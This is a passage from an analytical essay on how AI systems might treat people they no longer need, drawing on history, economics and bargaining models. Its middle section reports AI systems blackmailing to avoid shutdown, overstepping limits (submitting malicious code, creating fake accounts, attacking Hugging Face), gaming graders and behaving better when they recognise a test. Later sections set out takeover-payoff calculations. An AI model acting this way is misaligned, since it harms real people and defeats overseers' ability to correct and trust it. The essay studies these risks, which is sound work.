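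### Alive, comfortable or in control?

Someone living in a shelter on a ruined planet still counts as a survivor in these estimates. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that survivors would live much more comfortably. If a superintelligent system kept people alive at all, it could give them excellent medicine and housing with few extra resources, because it would be short of matter and energy, not skill.

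The essay also gives a reason why useless people might be safer from cruelty than useful ones. Farm animals suffer because farmers make money from them. An AI system that wanted nothing from people would have no motive to exploit them. But people's share of resources would limit what they and their descendants could become, and they could never take back control.

People who care about having a say would therefore be worse off even in great comfort. Mohseni examines this with a model in which the AI system has a limited goal, so insatiability is no longer the problem. People value both consumption and the power to correct the system, and no amount of consumption makes up for losing all of that power. If the system has all the bargaining power, people can be better off than before AI only if

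α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

Here c is the weight people give to control, ρ (rho) is how likely they are to correct the system if they have full control, and g is how much the system values what it achieves when left alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. If c = 0.25 and g = 1, the system needs an α of at least 0.29 when ρ is 0.1, but at least 0.78 when ρ is 0.9. The more likely people are to correct the system, the more it has to care about them to let them.

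This requirement doesn't rise with capability, so it is less severe than the requirement for insatiable goals. But it applies even to a system that could provide everything else people wanted while giving up almost nothing. Such a system might feed and house everyone but still stop them from changing its goal.

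## What happened to human groups whose labour or service was no longer needed?

Human governments and settlers have often had power over groups whose work they could do without, and their treatment of those groups has ranged from mass killing to generous pensions. These cases give some evidence about which conditions affect how such groups are treated, although both sides were human and nobody has yet observed an AI system deciding what to do with people it doesn't need.

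### When a government gains by killing a group

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) model a government's decision to kill members of another group. They predict that mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is large, the population is polarised, institutions constrain how the government shares that income, and labour is unproductive.

A simplified example shows how a group's usefulness can protect it. Suppose a ruling group of 6 million people shares a country with another group of 4 million, and the law splits $10 billion a year of oil revenue equally, so everyone gets $1,000. If the government killed the whole second group, the ruling group would gain $4 billion a year, raising each member's share to about $1,667. But it would also lose the taxes and trade that the second group's work had provided. If these were worth $1,500 a year for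 each person killed, the ruling group would lose $6 billion a year, more than it gained. If machines had reduced the figure to $500, it would lose only $2 billion a year, and the killing would be profitable.

The motive disappears if the government can keep all the oil money, since it then gets everything without losing anyone's work. Rules that force it to share can therefore increase the danger. Unequal sharing is also dangerous, because a group that gets nothing has more reason to rebel.

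Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions with data on countries and ethnic groups. The results support their predictions about oil, gas and diamonds, and about the other main factors. The finding on labour is harder to interpret than the one on resources because countries with unproductive labour are poor. Poor countries often have weak courts and a recent history of war, either of which could make mass killing more likely.

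The same calculation could apply to an AI system that had to pay people a share of its output, if courts could enforce the payments but couldn't protect the people receiving them. A government's own forces may refuse to kill, and other states may punish it, but neither would restrain an AI system that had its own machines and had already taken over the world.

### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted labour

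Colonial history allows a rough comparison between groups whose labour the stronger side wanted and groups whose land it wanted. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers who came for land had a lasting reason to remove the people living on it. He points to how differently the United States defined race for enslaved people and Native Americans. Slaveholders gained from counting the children of enslaved women as slaves, because each child added to their wealth. Native Americans had claims to land, so officials gained from definitions of ancestry that reduced the number of people who counted as Native American.

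In Tasmania, British settlers wanted pasture for sheep and had convicts to do the work. Within about 30 years, violence, disease and deportation had reduced several thousand Aboriginal people to a couple of hundred. By contrast, colonies that depended on mines and plantations usually tried to keep a workforce.

Colonisers who needed workers did not necessarily treat them well. Planters in the Caribbean worked enslaved people to death and bought replacements from Africa. A planter who could replace a worker cheaply had little reason to keep that worker alive. Millions also died in the Congo Free State, where Leopold II's agents forced people to collect rubber.

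A need for labour has also failed to prevent extermination. When German troops set out to destroy the Herero people of South West Africa in 1904, Governor Theodor Leutwein objected, partly because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. The general in command went ahead, and most of the Herero died. The German government later withdrew the extermination order, and the army put survivors in camps and forced them to work.

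These cases do not isolate the effect of usefulness. Disease killed many Indigenous people regardless of what the colonisers wanted, and many colonies wanted both land and labour. Still, the cases suggest that people are in most danger when they occupy something valuable and the stronger side has another source of labour. An AI system that had robots for labour and wanted land for solar panels would be in the same position as the Tasmanian sheep farmers. Unlike the farmers, it would have no government or public in another country that might restrain it, although these often did little to restrain settlers.

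### When work loses its value

People whose work loses its value may also become more willing to fight. Dube and Vargas (2009), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied this in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas had been fighting the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Their records of more than 21,000 violent events between 1988 and 2005 came from newspapers and from priests in remote areas.

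A rise in a commodity's price can affect violence in two ways. It can raise wages, which makes joining an armed group less attractive. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect. It can also raise incomes, which leaves more for armed groups to steal. This is the rapacity effect. Growing coffee takes many workers, so its price should mainly affect wages. Producing oil takes expensive equipment and few workers, so its price should mainly affect how much there is to steal.

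To separate the two, Dube and Vargas compared violence across about 900 municipalities as world prices changed. If a fall in the coffee price increases violence by lowering wages, violence should rise most where farmers grow the most coffee. The comparison also controls for anything that affected the whole country in the same year and for lasting differences between municipalities.

Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. The draft estimates that this fall increased guerrilla attacks in the average coffee municipality by 4%, paramilitary attacks by 7%, clashes by 8% and casualties by 6%, relative to places that grew no coffee. Wages in coffee areas also fell. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 13% in the average municipality that produced oil and 27% in the average one with a pipeline. Local governments in oil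 areas received more revenue, and armed groups took some of it through corrupt or frightened officials.

Dube and Vargas checked several other explanations. Farmers might have switched from coffee to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, but satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas. The army might have become less active, but government attacks rose after both price changes. The pattern for coffee also held for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco, and the pattern for oil held for coal and gold.

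Later research broadly supports the distinction. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined 46 natural experiments from a literature of more than 350 quantitative studies. Commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average, because opposite effects cancelled out. Higher prices for farm goods that take a lot of labour reduced conflict, while higher oil prices increased it. But higher prices for minerals that people dig by hand, which are easy to steal, also increased conflict. More valuable work therefore doesn't bring peace if armed groups can seize the product.

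In the earlier study, farm prices did not seem to affect the start of full civil wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, attributes this to how the study measured prices. The study weighted each crop by its recent share of a country's exports. If farmers abandon their coffee because they expect a war, the weights change, and the measure no longer reflects prices alone.

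Using fixed weights and data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, Ciccone found that a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30%, for example from 2% to about 1.4% in a given year. With changing weights, the effect was generally less than half as large and not statistically significant.

Automation could resemble a fall in coffee prices and a rise in oil prices at the same time. Wages would drop, so armed groups could recruit people more cheaply, while more of the economy's income would come from data centres and robots that somebody might seize. Both changes would make conflict more likely, but the Colombian estimates suggest that either one alone may have only a modest effect, since violence rose by less than a tenth when the price of coffee fell by two-thirds.

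The risk of conflict also depends on whether fighters can reach the wealth. Ciccone reports that Andersen and colleagues (2022) found that higher oil prices increased conflict in countries with large onshore reserves but reduced it in countries whose oil was mostly offshore. Well-guarded data centres might be more like offshore platforms than pipelines, because fighters would find them hard to reach.

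All this evidence concerns violence between people, so we can learn little from it about whether an AI system would attack. Falling wages do not lead an AI system to fight. The opportunity cost effect will also weaken if armies and rebels stop needing human fighters, since cheap recruits are then worth less to them.

### Trading partners that can replace each other

A state can depend heavily on foreign trade without depending on any particular country. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, argue that this is why more trade has not always brought more peace. If a country buys all its grain from one neighbour, a war with that neighbour cuts off its supply. If it buys equally from ten countries, a war with one of them cuts off only a tenth, so it has less reason to make concessions in a dispute.

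In their model, as in Fearon's account, disputes can turn into wars because leaders bluff about private information. Trade between the two countries makes escalation less likely by giving them more to lose, while trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely.

Martin and colleagues tested this on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000, from displays of force up to full wars. To reduce the risk that conflict was affecting trade instead of the reverse, they measured trade four years earlier. They also repeated the analysis using changes in trade that came from outside the pair of countries, such as European tariff cuts for poor exporters.

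The effects were largest for pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. For these pairs, Martin and colleagues calculated how likely a military conflict would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade between the two countries | Trade with the rest of the world | Chance of military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual level | Actual level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | Actual level | 4.81% |
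| Actual level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growing trade therefore raised the risk of conflict between neighbours by about a fifth, from 3.67% to 4.46%. The effect was much smaller for countries between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres apart, and close to zero beyond that. The result for trade with the rest of the world held up in nearly every check. The peaceful effect of trade between the two countries was statistically less certain, possibly because data on trade between hostile countries are poor. Many earlier studies found that countries that traded more with each other fought less, but some found the opposite.

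This suggests that an AI system that needs people could have a strong reason to keep the peace with humanity as a whole but almost none to keep it with a particular country. If 20 countries could supply equal shares of the repairs the system needed, attacking one of them would endanger only 5% of the supply, and the system might quickly buy the missing repairs from the other 19. The other countries might prevent this by refusing to trade with an attacker, as states do when they impose sanctions. No country in the data stopped needing trade altogether, so the data can't show what happens when one side does.

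### What happened to citizens when armies shrank

Mass armies gave ordinary men an importance that they have since largely lost. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles the army sizes of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, food and ammunition had to travel by wagon or come from the surrounding land, so an army of millions would have starved. Railways removed this limit, and states could then mobilise up to about 10% of their population. From the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

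Armies grew sharply relative to population after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. The French Revolution had no clear effect on army size across the 13 powers studied, although many scholars credit it with creating the mass army. Countries with more kilometres of railway mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer.

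The evidence that technology changed the size of armies is stronger for their growth than for their decline. States that wanted large armies might have built railways for them, but Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments seldom laid extra track because they expected a war. The paper has no similar evidence for cruise missiles, so states may have bought them because they had already decided to have smaller armies.

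Mass warfare also changed politics at home. Onorato and colleagues note that the mass wars of the twentieth century came with higher taxes on the rich and a large fall in the share of income going to the richest. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen as young as 19, but barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In 1971, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

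Military service was neither necessary nor enough to gain the vote. New Zealand's women could vote from 1893, although nobody expected them to fight. Prussia conscripted poor men for decades while its electoral system gave the rich far more influence. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but many in the South could not vote until 1965.

The period after armies stopped needing conscripts is more relevant to AI. The United States ended conscription in 1973, two years after lowering the voting age to 18, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain and France also ended conscription without taking the vote from anyone. Top rates of income tax did fall sharply in Britain and the United States during the 1980s, as one would expect if soldiers' sacrifices had helped to justify high rates, but there are many other explanations. Governments kept the welfare state, and rich countries now spend a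 larger share of their output on social programmes than in 1980.

So rights that people gain while a state needs them can outlast the need, which is some support for securing protections early. However, young men who were no longer needed as soldiers were still useful as workers and taxpayers. Taking away their vote would have required the support of other voters, including their parents, and a government that tried would have faced strikes and riots. An AI system that did all the work and controlled the police would face much less resistance to taking away people's rights.

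### Governments that live off oil

Governments of oil states come closer to not needing their citizens' work, which is why Kulveit and colleagues use these states in the gradual disempowerment argument. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil revenue lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces demands for a say in politics. It also pays for security forces. Finally, it can make a country rich without moving people into the jobs and education that often help them organise.

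Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil and other natural resources hinder democracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries with oil differ from others in many ways, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods rather than comparing countries with each other. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the income as well as how few workers produce it.

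Norway remained one of the world's most democratic countries after it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It already had strong parties, courts and unions, and most Norwegians kept working in other industries. Several Gulf monarchies have given their citizens little political power but a comfortable life. Losing influence over the government has therefore not always made people poor and has rarely led their rulers to kill them.

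Rulers of oil states still depend on soldiers, police, foreign workers and allies abroad. A ruler who could get both production and security from AI systems would not depend on them, so the evidence from oil states probably understates how much influence people would lose.

### Who protects people who produce little?

Pensioners are the largest group that receives much more from the economy than it adds. Rich countries spend around 8% of their output on public pensions. Old people can vote, many own homes and savings, and younger voters care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners' safety rests on all of these, so it is hard to know how well any one of them would protect pensioners alone.

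Disabled people have had fewer of these protections. Nazi Germany, for example, decided that they were a burden, and between January 1940 and August 1941 its officials took about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes and murdered them in gas chambers. Doctors chose the victims using forms that recorded, among other things, what work each patient could do. The regime had for years spread propaganda about how much such patients cost to keep.

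In a sermon in August 1941, the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings and warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could also kill old people and soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler stopped the gassing programme that month, after growing public unease. Doctors and nurses then went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation, and more people died in this phase than in the first.

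The episode is evidence that a modern state can kill people because it considers them useless, even when they have no land it wants and pose no threat. It is also evidence that sympathy and a sense of common vulnerability can partly restrain such a state. Galen's argument worked because his listeners could imagine becoming disabled or old, a fear that an AI system would not share.

Since the Second World War, most states have adopted laws against discrimination, and nearly all have joined the 2006 United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people. Courts, charities and disabled people's own organisations can use these laws against a government. But the laws depend on judges, voters and officials who are willing to enforce them.

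Small isolated peoples have a different kind of protection. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, where perhaps a hundred people live without regular outside contact. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed there in 2018, the authorities did not punish them. India can easily leave the island alone because there is nothing there that it badly needs.

The Yanomami of the Amazon live on land with gold under it. Brazil recognised their territory in 1992, but an estimated 20,000 illegal miners later moved in, bringing malaria and polluting the rivers with mercury. In 2023, the government declared a health emergency and began to remove the miners. The legal protection had not kept the miners out, but it gave the government grounds to remove them once it chose to. Both cases fit Byrnes's view that rules would protect people from AI systems only while someone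 could enforce them, although enforcement is easier when nobody wants what the weaker side has.

### Horses and mitochondria

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars took over their work. Owners sent many to slaughter, but the population could have fallen this far without it. If one horse in 20 dies each year and nobody breeds replacements, only a tenth of the herd is left after 45 years. The number of horses later rose to around 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

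A population can shrink by nearly nine-tenths without any conflict because the stronger side stops supporting it, as happened with horses. Their decline was so steep partly because owners decided which horses could breed and how much land they got. People make these decisions for themselves, own property and can object. They would lose this advantage over horses if AI systems came to control their food and housing.

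As Mohseni reports, biologists have found that relationships between species that help each other also often break down when one partner stops needing the other. While these relationships last, each partner can often withhold something to stop the other from cheating. Soybean plants, for example, reduce the oxygen supply to root bacteria that fail to provide nitrogen.

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Their partnership with their hosts has lasted more than a billion years, but it is unequal. Mohseni notes that most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, which put the host in control.

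At least one host has lost its mitochondria entirely. In 2016, a team led by Anna Karnkowska reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has none, although its ancestors had them. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy by other means. Its relatives still have a reduced mitochondrion, which helps make small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. *Monocercomonoides* acquired genes from bacteria that let it make these clusters elsewhere in the cell, and after that it could survive without the mitochondrion.

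In that case, a single remaining task had probably been enough to preserve the partner for a very long time, much as a few unautomated jobs could keep AI systems dependent on people. But *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria through mutation and natural selection over many generations, whereas an AI system could work out in advance which tasks it still needed people for and set out to automate them.

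## What do tests and incidents show about present AI systems?

Unlike a horse or a mitochondrion, an AI system could plan how to manage without its human partners. The arguments about war assume that AI systems will pursue goals against people's wishes, that many of them can act together, and that they will weigh gains and losses before choosing to fight or bargain. Researchers can compare these assumptions with how present systems behave.

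### Acting against people's wishes

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested how 16 models from several developers behaved in fictional companies. In the best-known test, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

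Some models in the tests acted harmfully when they faced only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans, but they almost never did when they faced neither. This suggests that models respond to such threats and conflicts. However, Anthropic designed the test so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid the shutdown, and all the people were fictional.

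By 2026, models had acted against real people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was normal for AISI's tests at the time, and its safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

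Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task that people had given it, so the incident is not evidence of a hidden aim. It is closer to Hawking's flooded anthill, because the maintainer was in the way of the task. Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports its safety tests, also states that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goal. Analysis of its internal workings indicates that it recognises these actions as transgressions at the time.

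In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but other developers' models gave similar results.

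Cheating is more widespread. The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. AISI says that in one test, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The institute thinks that how developers train a model strongly affects how it cheats, so this behaviour does not simply follow from greater capability.

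Severe cases still seem rare. When Anthropic searched its test records for unintended internet access, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. In those four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet. These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment than the AISI incident, because Claude had a better reason to think it was harming nobody.

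### When models suspect a test

Present models often suspect that they are being tested. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, was more aware of its situation than its recent predecessors.

Suspicion matters more if it changes what a model does. Anthropic looked for this effect in the model's internal activity and found it in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the model's system card, which cheema criticises for giving little detail on whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

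Other tests suggest that the effect can be large. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that invited cheating, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the slightly older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and quick, so its results are tentative.

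Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of the tests it recognises and 34% of the cases it takes for real work. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured cheating rate will be about 10%, less than a third of the rate in real use.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one run, it concluded that the "solution" to the puzzle was to blackmail Kyle, the fictional executive. Tests like Anthropic's may therefore overstate how badly a model would treat a real executive.

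AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models detected that they were being evaluated.

An AI model may behave differently in a test without trying to deceive anyone, unlike the well-meaning system in Mohseni's model, which hides its strength to avoid a halt. But good behaviour in tests is now weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour may be more informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking it seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that readily persuades itself that its victims are not real is dangerous to real people.

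### Hundreds of agents acting together

The best evidence that AI systems can act together comes from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, and they published their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

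OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents, and one of them started a message board. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

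The agents divided up the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents claimed ownership of shared equipment, vetoed each other's plans and signed important messages to prevent impersonation. They also made mistakes. Some overwrote others' work, and one announced a risky plan but left only about 40 seconds for objections.

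Most of the agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the test was scored. The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
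| Obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The agents pursued their goal with great persistence, but the attack was unnecessary because they had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They wrongly believed that a checker would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Their mistake is closer to the misjudgements that Goldstein expects to cause wars than to the well-informed calculation in the basic bargaining model.

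Agents often risked their own success for the group. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, and one agent's reasoning ended with the words "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought their own task was already lost, so they had little to give up. Still, Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, and explicit trades between agents were very rare. If future AI systems behave like this, the temptation to free-ride may not stop them from acting together, whether to protect people or to attack them.

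The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for some hours joined anyway. A few showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulation. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening.

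The agents cooperated on a large scale against people's wishes, but in conditions that made cooperation easier. About 95% of them were copies of one unreleased research model, and their tasks were very similar. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain what they did. When they considered altering their records, their stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. Systems from rival companies with conflicting goals might find it much harder to cooperate. The investigators relied on AI agents, including copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records, so some details may be wrong.

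One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. A commenter on the post suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and communicated and hid their actions because doing so helped. The incident is no less worrying under this explanation, because agents with an ordinary goal still sought passwords, equipment and allies, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

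### Models that work for the grade

Training may help explain why the agents focused so much on the scorer. A grader, usually another program, decides which of a model's attempts earn a reward. The model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward instead of what people want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

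The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted.

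Training an open OpenAI model to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The models in these experiments clearly learned something their developers did not intend, but the o3 versions had received no safety training and were not products. The results also come mainly from coding tasks, and models sometimes recognise such experiments as tests.

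Whether a model's goal of getting good grades is insatiable depends on exactly what the goal is. If it is only to get a good grade on the current task, people can satisfy it easily, because raising a grade only means changing a number. Suppose honest work earns an average grade of 0.7 out of 1, while trying to seize control of the grader earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Trying to seize control then gives a higher grade on average only if the chance of success is above 70%. If people raise the average grade for honest work to 0.95, the chance has to be above 95%.

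A model whose goal is the largest possible total of grades is much harder to satisfy. It might expect a total of 950 from doing 1,000 more tasks for people. If it controlled the grader and enough computers, it might award itself a million perfect grades. An attempt to gain that control with a 0.1% chance of success would then have an expected total of 1,000, more than it could earn honestly. Even a model whose goal is a single good grade might use extra resources to make sure nobody changed it, like Bostrom's system that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

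No experiment here settles which of these descriptions fits, and the agents that gave up their own chances to help others don't fit either one neatly. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect something else, for example by avoiding modification. The second kind has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect what it cares about. Control over grading therefore gives people leverage over such a model, which they could lose just as they could lose their value as workers.

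### Language models in nuclear crises

Simulated military crises test more directly whether models bargain in the way the theory of war assumes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models acted for states in nuclear confrontations. All of them made nuclear threats, but they differed greatly in how willing they were to use nuclear weapons. Models often used smaller, tactical nuclear weapons to pursue their aims, but full-scale war was rare. Twice, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that the simulation's random escalation turned into full-scale war.

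Models that were losing sometimes became less aggressive, but they never made even a symbolic concession. The paper suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to surrender, or that models predict that any concession would ruin their reputation.

A side that never concedes can cause a war that, in the bargaining model, both sides should avoid. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and one side's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2. That side now expects only 0.1 from fighting, so it should accept any larger share. Its opponent expects 0.7. If the weaker side still insists on half, the opponent does better by fighting, although a split of 0.2 and 0.8 would leave both better off than war.

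These simulations are better evidence of how models might advise or act for governments than of how they would pursue their own goals. A model playing a national leader loses nothing if its country loses, and it may be copying how leaders behave in books and films. In an earlier war game, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language models broadly agreed with human experts but could be more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control, which is closer to the kind of deal that people and AI systems might need.

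### Do models treat useful people better?

None of these studies varied how useful people were to an AI system, or how much people could harm it. The 2025 blackmail tests came closest, because they varied whether the model faced replacement. But they can't show whether a model would be more likely to harm Kyle if it no longer needed him, or less likely if he could no longer shut it down.

An experiment could separate these effects. Suppose an AI agent runs a simulated factory and can take electricity from a nearby town. The town could supply half of the factory's repairs, a twentieth of them, or none, depending on the version. The researchers would separately vary how much electricity the town had and whether it could sabotage the factory. If trade prevents conflict, the agent should take more electricity as the town's repairs become less important. If Barnett is right, the agent should leave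 the town alone more often as the town loses both its electricity and its ability to sabotage the factory.

The agent might well realise that the town was not real. The comparison would still be useful if the agent was equally suspicious in every version, because the researchers would be measuring differences between versions, not how often the agent behaved well overall. Højmark and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

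## What could keep the peace when people are no longer needed?

No experiment has yet shown how AI systems treat people they don't need, so nobody has a tested way to keep the peace with them. Writers have proposed legal rights, payments, borders, shared laws and penalties. Most of these would probably help while AI systems still depend on people. It is less clear whether they would work once AI systems had nothing to lose if cooperation ended. A proposal that would stop working then may still be worth adopting if it gives people time to find a more lasting one.

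### Legal rights for AI systems

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett presents legal rights partly as a way to make AI systems honest. An AI system whose owner can retrain or delete it has a reason to pretend it shares the owner's goals. If it could own property and make contracts, it could admit to wanting something else and earn the means to get it. Barnett thinks people would give up little if AI systems turned out to be aligned, because the systems could donate their income to people. Barnett would combine rights with some controls and would not grant every right a system asked for.

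Byrnes compares this to giving burglars money so that they don't have to sneak around. A system with property rights can be open about wanting property, but it still has to hide any wish that the law forbids. In the comments on Barnett's post, Alex Mallen objects that if people grant full autonomy before they have good evidence of alignment, powerful and selfish systems will probably gain absolute power. Mallen would rather pay AI systems now and promise them autonomy later, once people have verified that they can be trusted.

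Barnett's case is strongest for AI systems that are too weak to take over, because they have few other ways to get what they want. Rights may also shorten the period in which rights help keep the peace. Suppose AI systems own 1% of the world's productive assets, and their holdings grow by 30% a year while everyone else's grow by 3%. After about 20 years they would own half, including perhaps the mines and chip factories that would make them independent. Trade with people would then give them little reason to keep the peace, and people would rely on AI systems to respect human property.

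### Is payment enough?

Shlegeris replied to Barnett in June 2025 that AI companies could pay their AI systems, keep promises made to them, and use security measures to stop them from misusing their access. Companies treat human employees in much the same way. For example, a bank can pay its tellers fairly while making it hard for them to steal. This approach could achieve much of what Barnett wants without giving AI systems full legal rights, although Shlegeris leans towards making it easier for them to own property.

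Barnett answers that payment means little if the recipient can't be sure of keeping it. If aliens created a person in a laboratory and said that anyone who admitted to disagreeing with them might be frozen, but would be compensated after being revived, the person would have good reason to say nothing. Shlegeris agrees that legal enforcement would help, but thinks Barnett overstates its importance. Every deal carries some risk that the other side won't pay, and governments can also take away legal rights, especially from unpopular owners.

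Suppose an AI system values resources in proportion to their amount, and gets everything if it takes over and nothing if it tries and fails. It will accept a promised share of the resources only if that share, multiplied by the chance that people keep the promise, is at least as large as its chance of taking over.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Smallest acceptable share if people are 50% likely to pay | Smallest acceptable share if people are 90% likely to pay |
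|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | No share is enough | 100% |

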